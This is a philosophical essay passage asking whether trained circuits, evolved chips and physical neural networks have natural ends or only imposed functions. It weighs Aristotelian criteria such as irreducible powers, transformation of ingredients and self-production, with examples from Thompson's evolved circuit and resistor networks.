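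Peter Dillard objects that Ross's argument shows at most that we can't know from the physical facts what someone means. He invents "schmitosis", which is just like mitosis, the ordinary division of a cell, for a certain number of divisions but then produces cells with entirely different chromosomes. Every division so far fits both descriptions, yet cells really do undergo mitosis, and nobody infers that mitosis is not physical. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that the cases differ because Ross argues from the definite content of thoughts, and a dividing cell has no content.

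This reply limits what the argument can show about circuits. Feser grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a cell is definitely undergoing mitosis although its history also fits schmitosis. The unit's switching between voltages has no more meaning in itself than mitosis has. So a defender of the unit can say that it definitely has a certain pattern of voltages as its manifestation, even if Ross is right that it doesn't add or reason as people do. Feser can answer that the cell, unlike the unit, has a nature that makes its division definite. But that answer repeats his distinction between substances and artifacts, and Ross's argument adds nothing to it.

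### Why a role needs a normal case

Koons has also worked on errors with Alexander Pruss. In *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, they discuss functionalism about the mind, the view that having a mind consists in having states that play the right roles among inputs, outputs and one another. A simple role for a state S might be that when the system is in S and receives input I, it goes into state T and gives output O.

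The difficulty is what "if" means here. If it makes no claim about unrealized situations, the statement is true of anything that never receives the input, so even the moon would have a mind, though it never thinks. If it says what would happen, some people with minds fail the test. Koons and Pruss imagine someone wearing a bomb that would explode if she were ever in state S and received input I. The statement is then false of her, although the bomb never goes off and she thinks as well as anyone. Excluding outside interference does not help, because a disease could have the same effect as the bomb. Electro-finks raise a similar problem for conditional accounts of dispositions.

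Koons and Pruss conclude that the roles have to describe what normally happens, and that "normally" cannot just mean "usually". After a serious injury, the part of the brain that processes shapes may rarely or never do what it should, but processing shapes is still its function. The published abstract applies this to machines. What makes a machine an adder can't be that it always gives the sum, or that it always would, because any computer can malfunction.

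They consider three things that could determine what is normal:

- The first is the intentions of makers and users, which is why hammers are supposed to drive nails. This can't be the basis of minds, because every mind would then need an earlier mind to design or use it.
- The second is natural selection. Besides the aliens who rescue dying animals, they object that the first animal with a brain structure that produces consciousness would not itself be conscious. The structure would acquire its function only after it had helped that animal to reproduce, so consciousness would begin with the offspring.
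- The third is powers that belong to a thing's nature, which they accept.

A philosopher who believes in selected functions could say that function depends on history while consciousness depends on what a brain does, but she would be giving up the kind of functionalism they discuss. They also admit that normality could be left unexplained, so the "must" in their title is a little strong.

Their argument supports Feser's view of the faulty unit more than the view that the unit has its own standard of correctness. The regress that rules out makers and users as the source of minds doesn't arise here, since people made the unit and nobody thinks those people are artifacts. The unit's powers wouldn't supply the standard either. It now has a power to give a low output when both inputs are high. On Koons's account of what a thing is supposed to do, that output is wrong only if the unit's nature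 excludes this power, and if the unit has no nature, nothing excludes it.

### What a theory of computation needs

Koons and Pruss already believe in natural ends, so it is more telling that Coelho Mollo, who has no such commitment, finds purposes indispensable. *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* defends the mechanistic account of computation, on which a computer is a mechanism and computing is one of the things it is for. A mechanism is an organized set of parts that together produce some behavior, and not every mechanism is for something. The water cycle has parts that we can study separately, but if the climate changes it, it works differently but has not failed.

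He argues that dropping purposes from the account would cause three problems. First, a computer also generates heat, and there would be no objective reason to treat its computing as more important than its heating. Second, weather systems and much else might count as computers, since we can describe almost anything in computational terms. Third, nothing could miscompute, because an output is a mistake only if it differs from the one the system's purpose requires. Dewhurst has tried to do without purposes, so the question remains open, but the faulty unit shows how serious the third problem would be.

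The usual theories explain what a thing is for by what its material lets it do. For example, hearts are for pumping because muscle contracts and pushes blood. It is unclear how such a theory could give anything the purpose of computing, because computing doesn't depend on a particular material. A tool for scratching sapphires has to be diamond, while a corkscrew can be metal or plastic, as long as it is rigid enough to pull a cork. The material of a digital computer matters even less, as Searle suggested with his examples of pigeons and water pipes, because the computer needs only states that it can distinguish.

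Coelho Mollo's solution for computers is that designers start with a blueprint of logic gates and memory that specifies no material, then look for materials that fit it. A computer's purpose is independent of its material because the designers' intention was. For brains, he relies on functionalism: if thinking is a matter of the right pattern of causes, then that pattern, whatever it is made of, is what helped our ancestors survive.

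In a computer, the purpose that distinguishes errors from correct outputs can come entirely from people. Feser would agree, since this is what he means by an imposed end. The mechanistic account requires an end but not a natural one, so someone who thinks the unit has an end of its own needs another argument for that.

Brains are a harder case because nobody designed them. Feser agrees with Buechner that natural selection cannot determine which of two programs a brain runs if both would help survival equally well. Buechner considers whether something in nature itself, a "telos in Nature", could determine this, but he has little sympathy for the suggestion, which Feser welcomes. Someone who prefers Coelho Mollo's solution could accept this limit on selection and reply that selection still determines what counts as an error in many cases, because mistaking lions for bushes would be an error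 under any program that helped our ancestors survive.

### Functions from use

A trained network falls between these cases. People built it for a purpose, but nobody specified its weights. Several philosophers have therefore treated training as a counterpart of natural selection. On their view, if training preserved an internal state because it carried information about, say, grapefruit, then the state has the function of carrying that information and represents grapefruit. Such functions are etiological, meaning they depend on how a thing came about.

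*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, rejects this approach. Metasemantics is the study of what gives a state or a word its meaning. The paper instead proposes "deployment functions", which an AI system has when people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training consisted of predicting the next piece of text.

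One objection is that engineers can't have intentions about the parts of a network when they don't know what the parts do. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form tiny, fracture-resistant plates. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals helped it last. Similarly, a part of a network has a function if it contributes to what people use the whole network for, whether or not anyone has noticed the part.

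The paper claims three advantages for deployment functions. Etiological functions share the first two, which are that a part can malfunction and that a state meant to carry information can misrepresent. The third, which only deployment functions have, is that they set the standard by current use rather than training history. Researchers who study the insides of networks need that standard because they usually want to predict and prevent failures in the tasks people now use the networks for.

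This seems right about what engineers want to know, but it is less clear how the proposal deals with a part that has never worked. A part gets its function by contributing to the system's purpose, and a part that has always been faulty has contributed nothing. The paper describes a malfunctioning part as one that fails to make its "characteristic contribution", but what is characteristic of a part presumably depends on other parts like it or on its own past. So a part's function may depend partly on history after all, at least in a network that is the only one of its kind.

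Current use can also change whether a machine's output is an error, even when the machine's dispositions stay the same. Suppose people stop using the faulty unit as an OR gate, and years later an electrician wants either of two switches to turn a hall lamp on or off. She needs a circuit whose output is high when exactly one input is high, so she installs the faulty unit, and it works. If functions come from use, its low output for two high inputs was an error when people used it as an OR gate and is correct now. If they come from training that included this input, the output is still an error, even though repairing it would leave the lamp stuck on whenever one of the switches was on.

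## Where natural powers stop and imposed arrangement begins

Feser would say that a change of use like the electrician's could never alter what counts as damage to a vine, because the vine's own nature determines that. One of his tests for such a nature is whether the whole has powers that do not reduce to the powers of its parts. The living vine passes this test and the hammock fails, but many things are harder to place, such as things people make by changing the ingredients completely and machines they train without knowing how the result works.

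### Bread and Styrofoam

Aquinas thought that people can make new substances. In *Whether the substantial form of the bread remains in this sacrament*, an article on the Eucharist, he considers the objection that bread is artificial, so its form must be accidental. He replies that human skill can produce a substantial form, though only "by the power of natural energies". The baker mixes flour and water and lights the oven, and the fire turns the dough into bread.

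In *Aquinas*, Eleonore Stump (2003) explains the difference between bread and ordinary artifacts by what happens to the ingredients. If someone fits a metal blade to a wooden handle, the metal and the wood remain what they were, so the axe has only an accidental form. The flour and water in bread do not remain what they were before baking.

Stump's clearest example of a substance in *Emergence, Causal Powers, and Aristotelianism in Metaphysics* (2013) is a water molecule. When two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom combine, they share electrons, and a new arrangement replaces the one each atom had in isolation. The oxygen side of the molecule has a slight negative charge and the hydrogen side a slight positive charge. The positive side of one molecule can attract the negative side of another, forming a weak link called a hydrogen bond. The powers of the separate atoms, added together, would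 not include the power to form such bonds. The weight of an axe, on the other hand, is just the combined weight of its blade and handle.

Styrofoam looks like an artifact because people designed it, but *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts* (Marmodoro and Page, 2016) quotes Stump admitting that it seems closer to water than to an axe. She thinks this makes her way of separating substances from artifacts much less promising. The philosopher Michael Rota sees no problem for Aquinas here, since Aquinas already allowed that people can use natural powers to produce a substance.

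The chemistry supports Rota. Manufacturers make polystyrene by linking small molecules into long chains, which have properties that the small molecules lack. Filling the plastic with gas bubbles and molding it into a cup adds only a shape. So the plastic can be a new substance while the cup is an artifact, just as baking makes a new substance, bread, but slicing the bread for a sandwich does not. Plastic and bread both qualify as substances despite human involvement because natural processes turned their ingredients into something else.

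Marmodoro and Page agree that bread has a substantial form, but they call it a "deficient" substance because nothing in bread produces more bread. A baker has to bring the form about each time. By contrast, on their reading of Aquinas, a cat's form governs how the cat comes to be from its parents' matter and how it turns food into flesh.

### What it means to reduce to the parts

Stump defines an emergent thing as one whose properties and powers are not simply the sum of those its parts have separately. Marmodoro and Page object that a computer, a compass and an astrolabe would then be substances, because each can do things that none of its parts can do alone.

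The objection applies even to Stump's axe. Her example was its weight, but an axe can also split logs, which its blade and handle cannot do when separated. The hammock has a power of this kind too, and so does the unit that learned OR. No single transistor in the unit has weights, two inputs and an output that is high when either input is high.

One could make the test stricter by asking whether a power goes beyond what the parts can do in their actual arrangement. The axe, the hammock and the unit then fail, but water may fail too, because chemists can calculate its uneven charge from the laws that govern its nuclei and electrons. Stump says that the power to form hydrogen bonds depends on the properties of the parts if we consider them as the molecule organizes them. She thinks this description of the parts already includes the form of the whole.

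This seems right about the description, but it applies to the unit too, because "transistors connected like this, with these charges" already includes the unit's arrangement. So whether a power is irreducible depends heavily on how much of the arrangement we count among the parts. Nearly every useful device has an irreducible power if we count none of it, and perhaps nothing does if we count all of it.

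Stump's other criterion, whether the ingredients remain what they were, separates the cases better. It also distinguishes a computer chip's materials from its circuit. A manufacturer heats silicon in oxygen to grow a layer of silicon dioxide, which is a new compound. A phosphorus atom on its own keeps its electrons, but adding phosphorus atoms to a silicon crystal frees electrons to travel through the whole crystal. These materials have a fair claim to natural powers, even though they are made in a factory. Connecting them into a circuit, however, does not turn them into anything else.

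Training changes the components even less. The trainer relies on natural powers, such as the attraction between charges, just as a baker relies on heat. But a charged capacitor is still a capacitor, so by Stump's criterion, training the unit to compute OR is more like fitting a blade to a handle than baking bread.

Calling this the Aristotelian verdict may be too simple. Marmodoro and Page think that Aristotle, unlike Aquinas, counted artifacts as substances, though inferior ones, because their parts work together to perform a function. If so, the unit might be a lesser substance for Aristotle and not a substance at all for Aquinas. It would still have no end independent of people, since people chose the function its parts perform.

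### A circuit that used the quirks of its chip

The unit is an easy case partly because engineers designed it to be one. Digital engineers divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts affect one another, and treat small differences in voltage as irrelevant. They can then understand each part separately and run the same weights on any suitable chip. If the whole seems to be no more than its parts in a certain arrangement, the engineers intended this.

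In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex tried dropping these restrictions. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that had to tell apart two electrical signals, one switching on and off 1,000 times a second and the other 10,000 times. It had to output 5 volts for one signal and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip, and each of its cells responded in a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the signals it had to time.

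The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in the chip's memory. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, which 1,800 bits configured. He did not design the configuration. He used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modeled on natural selection:

1. A desktop computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the real chip, supplied five half-second bursts of each signal in random order, and scored how far apart the average output voltages were for the two signals.
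3. It kept the best string and produced 49 others by combining and randomly altering strings, with better strings more likely to be parents.
4. It repeated the testing and selection for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The best string of the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

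Thompson then tested which cells mattered by holding their outputs constant. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of them had no connected path to the circuit's output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields, effects that digital designers normally try to prevent.

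The circuit was correspondingly sensitive to temperature. During the search, the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the case to 43.0°C with a light bulb, the output for the fast signal sometimes dropped to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the case cooled to 23.5°C, the output for the slow signal sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit could measure time only through the behavior of its components, which changes with temperature.

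Thompson also loaded the final population of strings into a different corner of the same chip. The previously best string lost about 7% of its score there, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He did not try a second chip in this experiment. He expected differences between chips to cause trouble, and he planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that other evolved circuits produced a regular pulse whose frequency changed with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another.

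Thompson's circuit seems to have a power that is weakly emergent, in the sense used by the philosopher Mark Bedau, whose view Stump compares with that of Aquinas. A power is weakly emergent if it follows from what the parts do, but in such a complicated way that we may have to simulate every step to derive it. The circuit is harder to analyze into parts than the unit, since a cell may matter because of effects that no circuit diagram would show. But those effects are still physical interactions between parts of the chip. Thompson said that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon. This is impractical, but it does not suggest that anything beyond those interactions is involved.

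Still, Thompson's circuit avoids one of the difficulties with OR. Telling a fast signal from a slow one is a physical effect, like what a carburetor does, so nobody has to decide what counts as a 1. Even the pairing of signals with voltages came from the search. In generation 1,400, the best circuit's output was mostly high for the slow signal, but by generation 2,800 it was low for the slow signal and high for the fast one. Thompson's scoring formula measured only how far apart the two averages were, so either pairing could score well.

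Thompson's purpose therefore left something open that the circuit's history settled, but it did determine what would count as success. At 43.0°C the silicon conducts as silicon normally does at that temperature. The output is a mistake only because Thompson wanted the circuit to separate the two signals.

### Networks that learn in their own materials

Researchers have since trained neural networks in which a physical process replaces some of the digital arithmetic. In 2022, Logan Wright, Tatsuhiro Onodera and colleagues trained systems that used a vibrating plate, an analog electronic circuit and pulses of laser light. They sent data through each physical system and used a digital model of it to work out how to adjust its settings.

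Some newer systems do not use the digital model. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) describes an electrical network of 32 adjustable resistors connected at 16 points. Input voltages enter at some of these points, and currents spread until the output voltages settle. Each resistor then adjusts itself without a central processor or external memory.

Two resistors are enough to show how this kind of training works. Connect them in a line between 1 volt and 0 volts, and let the output be the voltage at the point between them. Call their conductances, which measure how easily current flows through them, G₁ (on the 1-volt side) and G₂. The output is

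G₁ / (G₁ + G₂).

If both conductances are 1, the output is 0.5 volts. Suppose the trainer wants 0.7. One round of training has three steps:

- In the free state, the trainer leaves the output alone. The voltage across each resistor is 0.5.
- In the clamped state, the trainer pushes the output part of the way toward the target, say to 0.6. The voltage across the first resistor is now 0.4 and across the second 0.6.
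- Each resistor squares its two voltages, subtracts the clamped result from the free one, and adds the difference to its conductance. The first adds 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, and the second adds 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11.

The conductances are now 1.09 and 0.89, and the output has risen to about 0.55 volts. Repeating the round moves the output closer to 0.7. Each resistor uses only the voltages across itself, but the trainer still supplies the target.

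Real resistors make small errors when they compare the two states. Suppose each also adds 0.01 to its conductance in every round. Training would keep the learned output close to 0.7 by holding the ratio of the two conductances nearly constant, but both conductances would keep rising instead of settling.

In *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a real network trained on several tasks. The network's state kept changing and could run through repeating cycles, which limited its precision and erased what it had learned about earlier tasks. They used a mathematical model to trace these effects to a bias in how the resistors update themselves. They also demonstrated a training method that greatly reduced the effects without a digital model of the network.

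This resembles Antiphon's example of a planted bed, which would sprout wood and not a bed. The resistors' own tendencies pull the network away from its task. If that task were one of their ends, it would be odd for their natural behavior to undo it.

Li and Mao (2025), in *Topological mechanical neural networks as classifiers through in situ backpropagation learning*, describe networks that use mechanical waves to classify iris flowers, penguins and seeds. They derive a two-step training rule that uses only local information, and they report that the networks remain accurate after some bonds are removed. *In situ local learning of dynamic network materials* (2026) describes training a material by sending an error signal back through it in reversed time, so that the material itself carries the information needed to adjust it.

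In optical networks, light does much of the calculating. *TRON* (2026) describes one with inputs on the scale of 10,000, in which data pass through the same optical equipment several times. A network trained only in simulation performed significantly worse on the real equipment, but it quickly recovered and then improved further once training continued there. *A scalable and programmable optical neural network in a time-synthetic dimension* (2025) reports the same kind of loss and attributes it to imperfections and to equipment drifting out of calibration. The researchers also trained their network in simulation, then corrected it with measurements from the hardware. *In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which an AI agent that writes code adjusts each device using only measurements.

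Temperature remains a problem, as it was for Thompson. *Beyond Noise* (2026) examines its effects on BrainScaleS-2, a chip that performs neural-network calculations with analog signals. Training with the chip in the loop generally produced the best models. Some models trained in simulation with added noise came close under certain conditions, and recalibrating the chip near its expected operating temperature made all the methods more robust. Some of the chip's errors change predictably with temperature, so the paper suggests modeling them explicitly, although each chip would then need its own calibration.

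Researchers have also made progress on moving a trained system from one device to another. Some systems leave the physical device untrained and train only a readout, a set of weights that converts the device's responses into an answer. A readout trained on one device often works poorly on a supposedly identical one. *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework* (2026) describes training a single readout on the responses of several devices, then using it on a device not used in training. Thompson had planned something similar with his ten chips.

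### What it means for a computation to be mortal

In a 2022 paper, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton distinguished ordinary computation, in which the same program or weights can run on another machine, from "mortal computation". Johannes Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton's explanation that the learned values are useful only for one piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware". Kleiner defines mortal computations negatively, as those that are not immortal, because nobody yet has a constructive definition.

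The word "mortal" suggests a living thing, and what a person has learned does depend on one particular brain. This can make it seem that a mortal machine has an end of its own, and that an ordinary computer lacks one because its weights could run on other hardware.

Whether a power comes from a thing's nature is a separate question from how easily that power can move to other material. Natural ends do not generally depend on one piece of matter. Every grain of salt has the same solubility, and a cutting from a vine can grow into another vine with the same tendencies. Some imposed ends, however, depend on very particular materials. A locksmith might file a key to fit one badly worn lock, but nobody would conclude that the key opens that lock by nature.

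The experiments also suggest that mortality comes in degrees. Thompson's best string kept about 93% of its score in another corner of the chip, and the optical network in *TRON* recovered after more training. Someone could also train a new device to match an old one's outputs, even if copying its settings would not work. If engineers learn to make more uniform devices, a computation that is mortal today might become easier to move, but the old device's ends would presumably not change.

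We can describe an ordinary computer's learned behavior without knowing much about silicon, which encourages the thought that people have imposed a program on indifferent matter. In Thompson's circuit or the resistor network, by contrast, the properties of the particular material help explain what the device does. This is a good reason to say that the device has its own dispositions, but the trainer's target is still not an end that the material would have had without the trainer.

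### Does a computer's organization do any work?

So far, the machines fail the test of irreducible powers only if we may explain them by their parts and how those parts affect one another. The cosmologist George Ellis thinks ordinary computers already have downward causation, which such explanations leave out. In *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology*, Ellis (2023) argues that causes operate at every level of a complex system, and that higher levels shape what happens at lower ones. Many philosophers call this top-down causation.

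For Ellis, anything that makes a difference to what happens counts as a cause. When wires connect a battery, a lamp and a switch, electrons flow through the lamp only if the switch closes the circuit. Whether the circuit is closed is a fact about the whole arrangement, and it determines what the electrons do. Insulation around a wire also constrains electrons, keeping them moving along the wire instead of sideways. Ellis counts such constraints as an updated version of Aristotle's formal cause.

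He sees the same relation throughout a digital computer. Each layer of its software uses the layer below as if it were a machine, and algorithms drive what happens in the hardware. The trained unit is a simple case. Its weights determine which transistors conduct when someone applies the voltages for (1, 0), so setting them for OR affects what the electrons do.

In the reviews published with *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology*, one reviewer sympathizes with Ellis but says he has not answered the skeptic. A skeptic could reply that talk of higher-level causes is merely convenient and that "all the real work" happens at the level of physical forces, in a way too complicated for us to follow.

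Ellis quotes the objection in the published paper and answers that real work happens at every level. For example, experiments show that the heart's pumping keeps cells alive, whatever anyone thinks about reduction. He adds that he is not trying to settle whether the higher levels follow from the lower ones.

This is a reasonable defense of medicine and engineering, but it concedes the point that matters for natural ends. The skeptic agrees that closing a switch lights a lamp, but she thinks that closing it consists in moving some metal atoms into a gap, and that the forces between particles then light the lamp. Ellis says that the difference between an open and a closed circuit cannot be described at the level of particles. But a complete list of the atoms' positions would specify whether there was a gap, even if nobody could read it. The same is true of the unit's weights, which consist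 of charges in certain places.

The philosopher Timothy O'Connor makes a related point in a passage that Ellis quotes. We may need higher-level concepts to explain events described in higher-level terms, but this shows only weak emergence, as in Bedau's account. Aquinas's substances need more than that, because their powers have to make a difference that is not explained by how the parts would behave elsewhere.

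The other reviewer suggested a more ambitious answer, and Ellis adopted part of it. An Aristotelian can deny that particles can be completely described apart from the larger things they belong to. The skeptic's list of atoms would then already include facts about switches and organisms. The reviewer finds support in one interpretation of quantum theory, on which the quantum world is incomplete without larger features such as heat baths (surroundings that can absorb heat).

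If this is right, the skeptic cannot treat physics as a self-contained lower level. But this point does not obviously favor organisms over computers, because a chip also gives off heat into its surroundings. An argument from heat baths would imply either that a laptop has the same kind of irreducible feature as a vine, or that the laptop's materials have it, leaving open which larger things share it.

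Ellis defends downward causation in computers, but he does not conclude that they have ends of their own. He restricts final causes to intelligent beings and the things they create, and so traces computers' purposes to people. The second reviewer objected that this was not Aristotle's view, on which every power is already directed at its manifestation. Ellis replied that he did not want to include such a broad notion of purpose.

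### Organisms are arrangements too

Feser's opponents can ask why an organism's powers should be any less reducible than a computer's. A vine also consists of ordinary atoms in a particular arrangement, and biologists explain how it draws up water and grows by describing its cells and molecules. If knowing the unit's parts and their connections is enough to show that its powers reduce, a complete account of the vine's molecules should be enough to show the same of the vine. We can call this claim, that the argument should work for both or for neither, the parity objection.

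Some Aristotelians answer that a real substance changes what its parts can do. Koons, in *Staunch vs. Faint-Hearted Hylomorphism*, argues that a substantial form is a power that elements gain from their structure, not merely the structure itself, and that this power causes the whole to come into being and persist. Hylomorphism is the view that things consist of matter and form. Simpson (2023), in *Hylomorphism*, similarly argues that composite things can have irreducible powers that affect the course of nature only if their forms transform their matter.

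This would justify a different verdict for the vine if vines transform their matter in this sense and computers do not. But the evidence is hard to produce. Electrons in a vine repel one another as electrons in a wire do, and biologists have not needed a special law for the electrons in a vine. Someone who accepts the reviewer's view of quantum theory can say that physics does not rule out irreducible forms, but that would not show that vines have them and laptops lack them. Without independent evidence, the Aristotelian is inferring the irreducible power from the belief that the vine is a substance, when the power was supposed to show that it is one.

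Stump's criterion gives a more definite answer. A vine turns water and carbon dioxide into sugars and then into new tissue, so these ingredients do not remain what they were, whereas the transistors in a circuit remain transistors. But this test separates chemical change from assembly, so it groups bread and Styrofoam with the vine. It does not explain why a vine would have an end, such as growing toward the light, that a slab of Styrofoam lacks.

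Marmodoro and Page offer the best reply, although they aim to interpret Aquinas, not to answer this objection. On their account, a substantial form is responsible for the existence and kind of every part of the substance. A cat makes its own bones and blood and replaces them from its food. The form of a saw, in contrast, may require hard material, but a smith has to choose the iron, which would be iron whether or not it became part of a saw.

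This difference does not depend on an unexplained power. Ellis similarly defines biological functions as the ways parts enable an organism to keep functioning from day to day. In a living vine, the roots supply water to the leaves and the leaves supply sugar to the roots, and together they keep producing more roots and leaves. The parts serve the vine that produces them, apart from anyone's purposes. The unit's transistors do not produce or maintain other transistors, and what they do is useful only to someone outside the unit.

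| | Can do what its separate parts cannot | Its ingredients have become something else | Produces and renews its own parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | Yes, it can split logs | No | No |
| Trained unit | Yes, it gives the outputs of OR | No | No |
| Thompson's circuit | Yes, it separates two signals | No | No |
| Styrofoam | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bread | Yes | Yes | No |
| Living vine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

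Self-production is not an irreducible power. A biologist could explain every step of the vine's growth by chemistry and still agree that the vine makes its own parts. The Aristotelian can therefore use self-production to distinguish vines from present computers, but only by giving up the claim that the vine's powers must exceed what its parts can do together. Anyone who thinks, as Feser does, that substances need such powers will find this distinction too weak. It also leaves out copper and stones, which Feser counts as natural objects although they do not produce their own parts.

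The line is also not perfectly sharp. The unit's memory circuit rewrites its own leaking charges, and whenever a resistor in the 32-element network changes, it alters the working conditions of other resistors. In both cases, though, the device renews only the state of its parts, such as a resistor's conductance, and the parts are still the ones that someone made and installed.

A machine that mined its own materials, built its own chips and replaced them as they failed would be a harder case. An Aristotelian might call it an artifact because engineers made its first parts. But Aquinas thought that people could produce a living frog by art, and that such a frog would have a substantial form. If the frog's origin does not settle whether it is an artifact, it is hard to see why the machine's origin should.
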